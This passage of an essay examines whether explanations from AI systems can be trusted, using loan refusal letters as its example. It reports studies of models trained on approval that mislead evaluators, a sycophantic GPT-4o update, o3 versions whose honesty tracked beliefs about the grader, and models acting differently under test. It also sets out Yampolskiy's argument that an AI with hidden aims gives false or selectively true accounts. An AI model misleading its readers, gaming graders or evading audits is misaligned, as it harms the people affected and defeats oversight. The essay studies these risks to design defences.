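Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they did not miss the faults through lack of effort.

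These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The model that scored the answers was never given the passage. Neither model had enough information to identify the right answer, so the training could reward only persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy in one of the three set-ups rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or correct the other two set-ups, and they accept that the general risk is real.

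The mistake makes the experiment a poor guide to ordinary training, but a fairly good model of a bank's refusal letter. An applicant can read the bank's argument but can't inspect the network, just as the scoring model was given an argument without the passage. If a bank trained its letter-writing system on customers' ratings, it would be rewarding explanations that those customers couldn't check.

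Similarly, in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but on one set of tests it also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. A commercial product had a related problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, for example by validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). According to OpenAI, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal.

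The clearest recent test of approval against usefulness comes from Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Volunteers read short social media posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of them also saw hints from a language model, such as "Look for" followed by a feature of the text. The researchers trained the model that wrote the hints in several ways:

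| Hints people saw | Correct on all posts | Correct on AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 45.4% |
| From the model before training | 51.2% | 42.4% |
| From a model trained on which hints people preferred | 54.0% | 44.9% |
| From a model trained to judge the posts correctly itself | 54.7% | 48.2% |
| From a model trained to help people judge correctly | 63.8% | 60.8% |

For the last method, Shu and colleagues collected about 21,000 human judgments and used them to build a simulator that predicted how people would respond to a given post and hint. They then rewarded the model for hints that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer.

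People chose the preference-trained hints over hints from leading commercial models 62.2% of the time. But those hints often pointed to signs of human writing, such as slang or emotion, even when an AI had written the post. The model in the fourth row judged 85.6% of posts correctly by itself, yet people given its hints did little better than chance. The hints were advice on how to read the posts rather than the model's own reasons, so the experiment tested their usefulness, not their faithfulness. It also didn't ask people to choose between the preferred hints and the most useful ones. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) did compare styles of explanation in this way, and the style that improved accuracy most ranked third in people's preferences.

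The study by Shu and colleagues is encouraging because it shows that developers can train explanations to do something better than win approval. But the method would work for other goals too. A bank could build a simulator from records of who appealed, then reward refusal letters that made appeals less likely. This would take less information than training letters to help people who were wrongly refused, because the bank would not need to know which refusals were wrong.

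Officials can make the problem worse without noticing. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve any fluent rationale, the developer counts their approvals as successes, and the next version of the system produces confident summaries that are even easier to skim. They present this as a possibility, not an experimental result. A benefits office that sent its clerks' approvals back to the vendor as training data would create the conditions for it.

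The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is uncertain. Its size depends on what developers reward and whether raters can check what they read. Wen and colleagues found that models rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often.

### Aims of its own

In 2019 Yampolskiy argued that an advanced AI system could easily give people highly believable lies. It could fit each lie to what a particular person is able to understand, and use its knowledge of human behaviour to do more than make the explanation look legitimate. The argument behind this has three premises:

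1. A capable system may come to pursue something other than what its developers intended.
2. A true account of its reasons would sometimes reveal this, and people would then stop it.
3. The system can predict which other account people would accept.

Conclusion: it will sometimes give a false account.

The third premise looks safe, because a simple simulator predicted people's responses to hints well. Yampolskiy had no experiments to support the first two. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have since produced some evidence for the first in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether models learn to follow the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, rather than the people it is supposed to represent.

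This is hard to test, because the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second set of documents reversed the two preferences.
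2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
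|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. On a range of coding tasks, models also sided with the grader more as training continued, while their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues didn't study explanations. Their main tests involved programming, and they used different model versions from the ones OpenAI released. Seeking a high score is also quite different from having a plan that people would want to stop. But the result matters for a regulator who plans to grade explanations, because a model like the later version would probably give true reasons if it predicted that the grader would check them, and agreeable ones if it predicted that the grader would reward only clear writing.

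Overseers also can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show why it acted. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, and that the reasoning it does write often doesn't clearly match its final action. Anthropic's interpretability team thinks written reasoning may reveal even less as models improve.

A system with hidden aims might not need to lie if the law required only a justification. Suppose a city uses an AI system to choose between three suppliers whose bids are about equally good. If the system favours one of them for a reason that nobody intended, it can still justify the choice by truthfully describing that supplier's merits. A justification requirement would stop it from choosing a clearly worse supplier, but would not reveal why it chose that supplier over the other two.

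The evidence supports taking this worry seriously for general-purpose models that have information about their graders and readers. The worry does not apply to the bank's scoring network, which turns a file into a number and has no information about who will read the letter. Yampolskiy's own paper also gives a reason to keep asking for explanations. He warns that if people get used to accepting an AI system's answers without explanations, they will not be able to tell when it begins to give wrong or manipulative answers.

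### True accounts that leave things out

Yampolskiy compares explaining advanced AI to people with explaining reproduction to a five-year-old. A parent may say that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together, which is true but incomplete, or that a stork brings the baby. The third worry is about false answers like the stork, and the fourth is about honest answers like the seed and the egg, where the speaker has to decide what the listener can understand.

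He also gives the example of a mortgage lender whose neural network considers a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred with their weights would be useless, so the system names the one or two most important. But the others also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

A letter that lists only the largest factors behind a refusal can mislead the applicant. Suppose an applicant falls 10 points short of approval. The two largest factors took off 3 and 2 points, and the other 98 together took off 5. A letter that lists the top two is accurate, but an applicant who corrects both gains only 5 points and is still refused.

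The lender can also choose from about 3.9 million sets of four factors out of a hundred (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 / 24). If each factor lowered the score a little, a letter citing any of these sets would be true. Some letters would lead the applicant to a mistake in the file, and others would make the refusal sound inevitable. If a model has learned from people's approval which letters cause the least trouble, it will tend to pick the second kind. This combination of the second and fourth worries seems more dangerous than either alone, because an auditor who checks each stated reason will find it correct.

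Looking inside a model may not reveal everything about how it works. The Hyperdimensional essay quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who suggests that many of a network's internal features may be too rare for researchers ever to pick out, and compares them to dark matter. The essay's author expects that people will be able to make such systems fairly predictable without ever fully explaining them, and concludes that regulations that require perfect explainability are unlikely to remain workable.

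That conclusion is right about perfect explainability, but hardly anyone needs that. An applicant wants to know which of the hundred factors are wrong and which would change the result, not the effect of every one. Something has to be left out, but the bigger problem is that the lender or its system decides what. Legislators can take over that decision by specifying how to select the reasons, for example by requiring a comparison with applicants who only just passed. They can also let the applicant ask about any factor the letter doesn't mention.

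### Four defences

People have suggested several ways to keep explanations honest. None of them meets all four worries.

| Defence | Compliance on paper | Training on approval | Aims of its own | Selective truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a checkable certificate | Partly | Yes, for the certified claim | Yes, for the certified claim | Yes, for the certified claim |
| Tests by a separate system | Yes, if the institution doesn't control them | Yes | Only if the model behaves the same under test | Yes, for the factors tested |
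| Interpretable models | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties for false reasons | Yes, if someone checks | Only if they affect training | Hardly | No |

A certificate, such as a formal proof, is evidence that a program can check without trusting whoever produced it. The bank could certify that its published formula, applied to the applicant's file, gives a score of 60. That would rule out a secret adjustment, but the certificate would still be valid if one of the late payments in the file belonged to someone else. An institution that wants to comply only on paper can also certify something that is easy to prove but irrelevant. Nobody knows how to write claims such as "this excuse was unreasonable" in a form that a program could check.

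The second defence is to have a different system work out the model's reasons by changing the input and rerunning the model, instead of asking the model for them. The results will be readable only if the tester chooses sensible changes. Altering a claimant's written statement one word at a time would generate thousands of useless results, so the tester should change facts instead, such as the date of a hospital appointment. Capable AI makes this defence stronger, because a good language model can suggest which facts to change and run the tests at little cost.

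This approach works well against fluent but false letters, because the tester ignores how well the letter reads. It is weaker against a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Højmark and colleagues saw some models do this, which is one reason they trained beliefs into their models instead of stating the grader's preferences in the task. An auditor can reduce the risk by using copies of real files with one fact changed, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Tests of the input also reveal little if the answer depends on something else, such as what the model expects its readers to do. The bank also shouldn't be free to hire whichever tester gives it the best results.

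Interpretable models are the most complete defence where they are available. A model made of three rules about age and prior offences leaves no room for a persuasive but false account, and all of it fits in the letter. People could read the rules even if a capable AI system had designed them, although they might not know why it had proposed those rules. The drafters would have to limit a model's size as well as its type because, as Yampolskiy points out, anyone could in principle turn a neural network into an enormous decision tree of "if" statements that people could read but not understand.

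A bank that uses a clear formula can still send a letter that explains nothing. A clear formula also can't guard against evasion in tasks such as drafting a judgment or summarizing evidence, because only large models do them well.

Penalties act on institutions rather than on models. They raise the right-hand side of the inequality, so they are the natural remedy for compliance on paper, provided somebody checks the reasons and finds the false ones. They do nothing about letters that are true but selective, and could make such letters more selective. If each stated reason has a 5% chance of being false and a false reason costs the bank €1,000, each reason costs it €50 on average, so the bank saves an average of €100 by giving two reasons instead of four.

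Something similar happens when the penalty is part of a model's training. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), researchers added influences to a model's questions, such as a sign of the user's bias, and trained it to report those that affected its answer. The training seems to have worked to some extent. The model became more likely to report that a user's bias had affected it, and not simply because it copied more of the question into its explanation. But its explanations also became shorter, especially when it detected no influence, because a short explanation has less room for a false claim. A law that punishes false reasons should therefore also set a minimum for what the letter contains, and punish the omission of any factor that would have changed the result.

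### Explanations as claims to be tested

Some people lie on their tax returns, and a good accountant can make a false return look convincing. Tax authorities still require returns, and they audit some of them. A return is useful partly because it commits the taxpayer to definite statements that an inspector can compare with the evidence. An explanation can serve the same purpose. If a bank gave no reasons for refusing a loan, it could not give false ones, but an applicant who suspected discrimination would have no statement to disprove.

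The evasion argument therefore succeeds against any rule under which people trust an output because they find its explanation satisfactory. Under such a rule, all four worries lead to a satisfied reader and an untested output. The rule could do more harm than having none if officials took the explanations as proof that the system worked and stopped checking. The argument is much weaker against a rule under which someone independent tests a sample of the explanations.

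How well sampling works depends on how common the false explanations are. If 7% of the bank's letters are seriously misleading, an auditor who properly tests 100 of them at random has only about one chance in 1,400 of missing the problem entirely:

0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007

But if a system misleads people in only one decision out of 10,000, the same audit will miss it 99% of the time:

0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

Sampling should catch a bank that sends out empty letters, or a model that has learned to please its readers, because both do so often. It offers little protection against a system that is honest except when the stakes are high. If a system is capable of such selective dishonesty, a good explanation from it should count as very weak evidence of safety. The institution would have to rely on certificates where they are possible, and otherwise limit what the system may decide.

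Evasion is also harder when the law requires the output itself to be understandable, and not only the reasons behind it, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues propose. If an AI system drafts a housing benefit rule with a dozen clear conditions, claimants can read the conditions they must meet, whatever the system's reasons for choosing them. They might still overlook a consequence that the system foresaw, as people sometimes do with laws drafted by lobbyists. But a court will apply the rule as written, and the legislature can change it once somebody notices the consequence.
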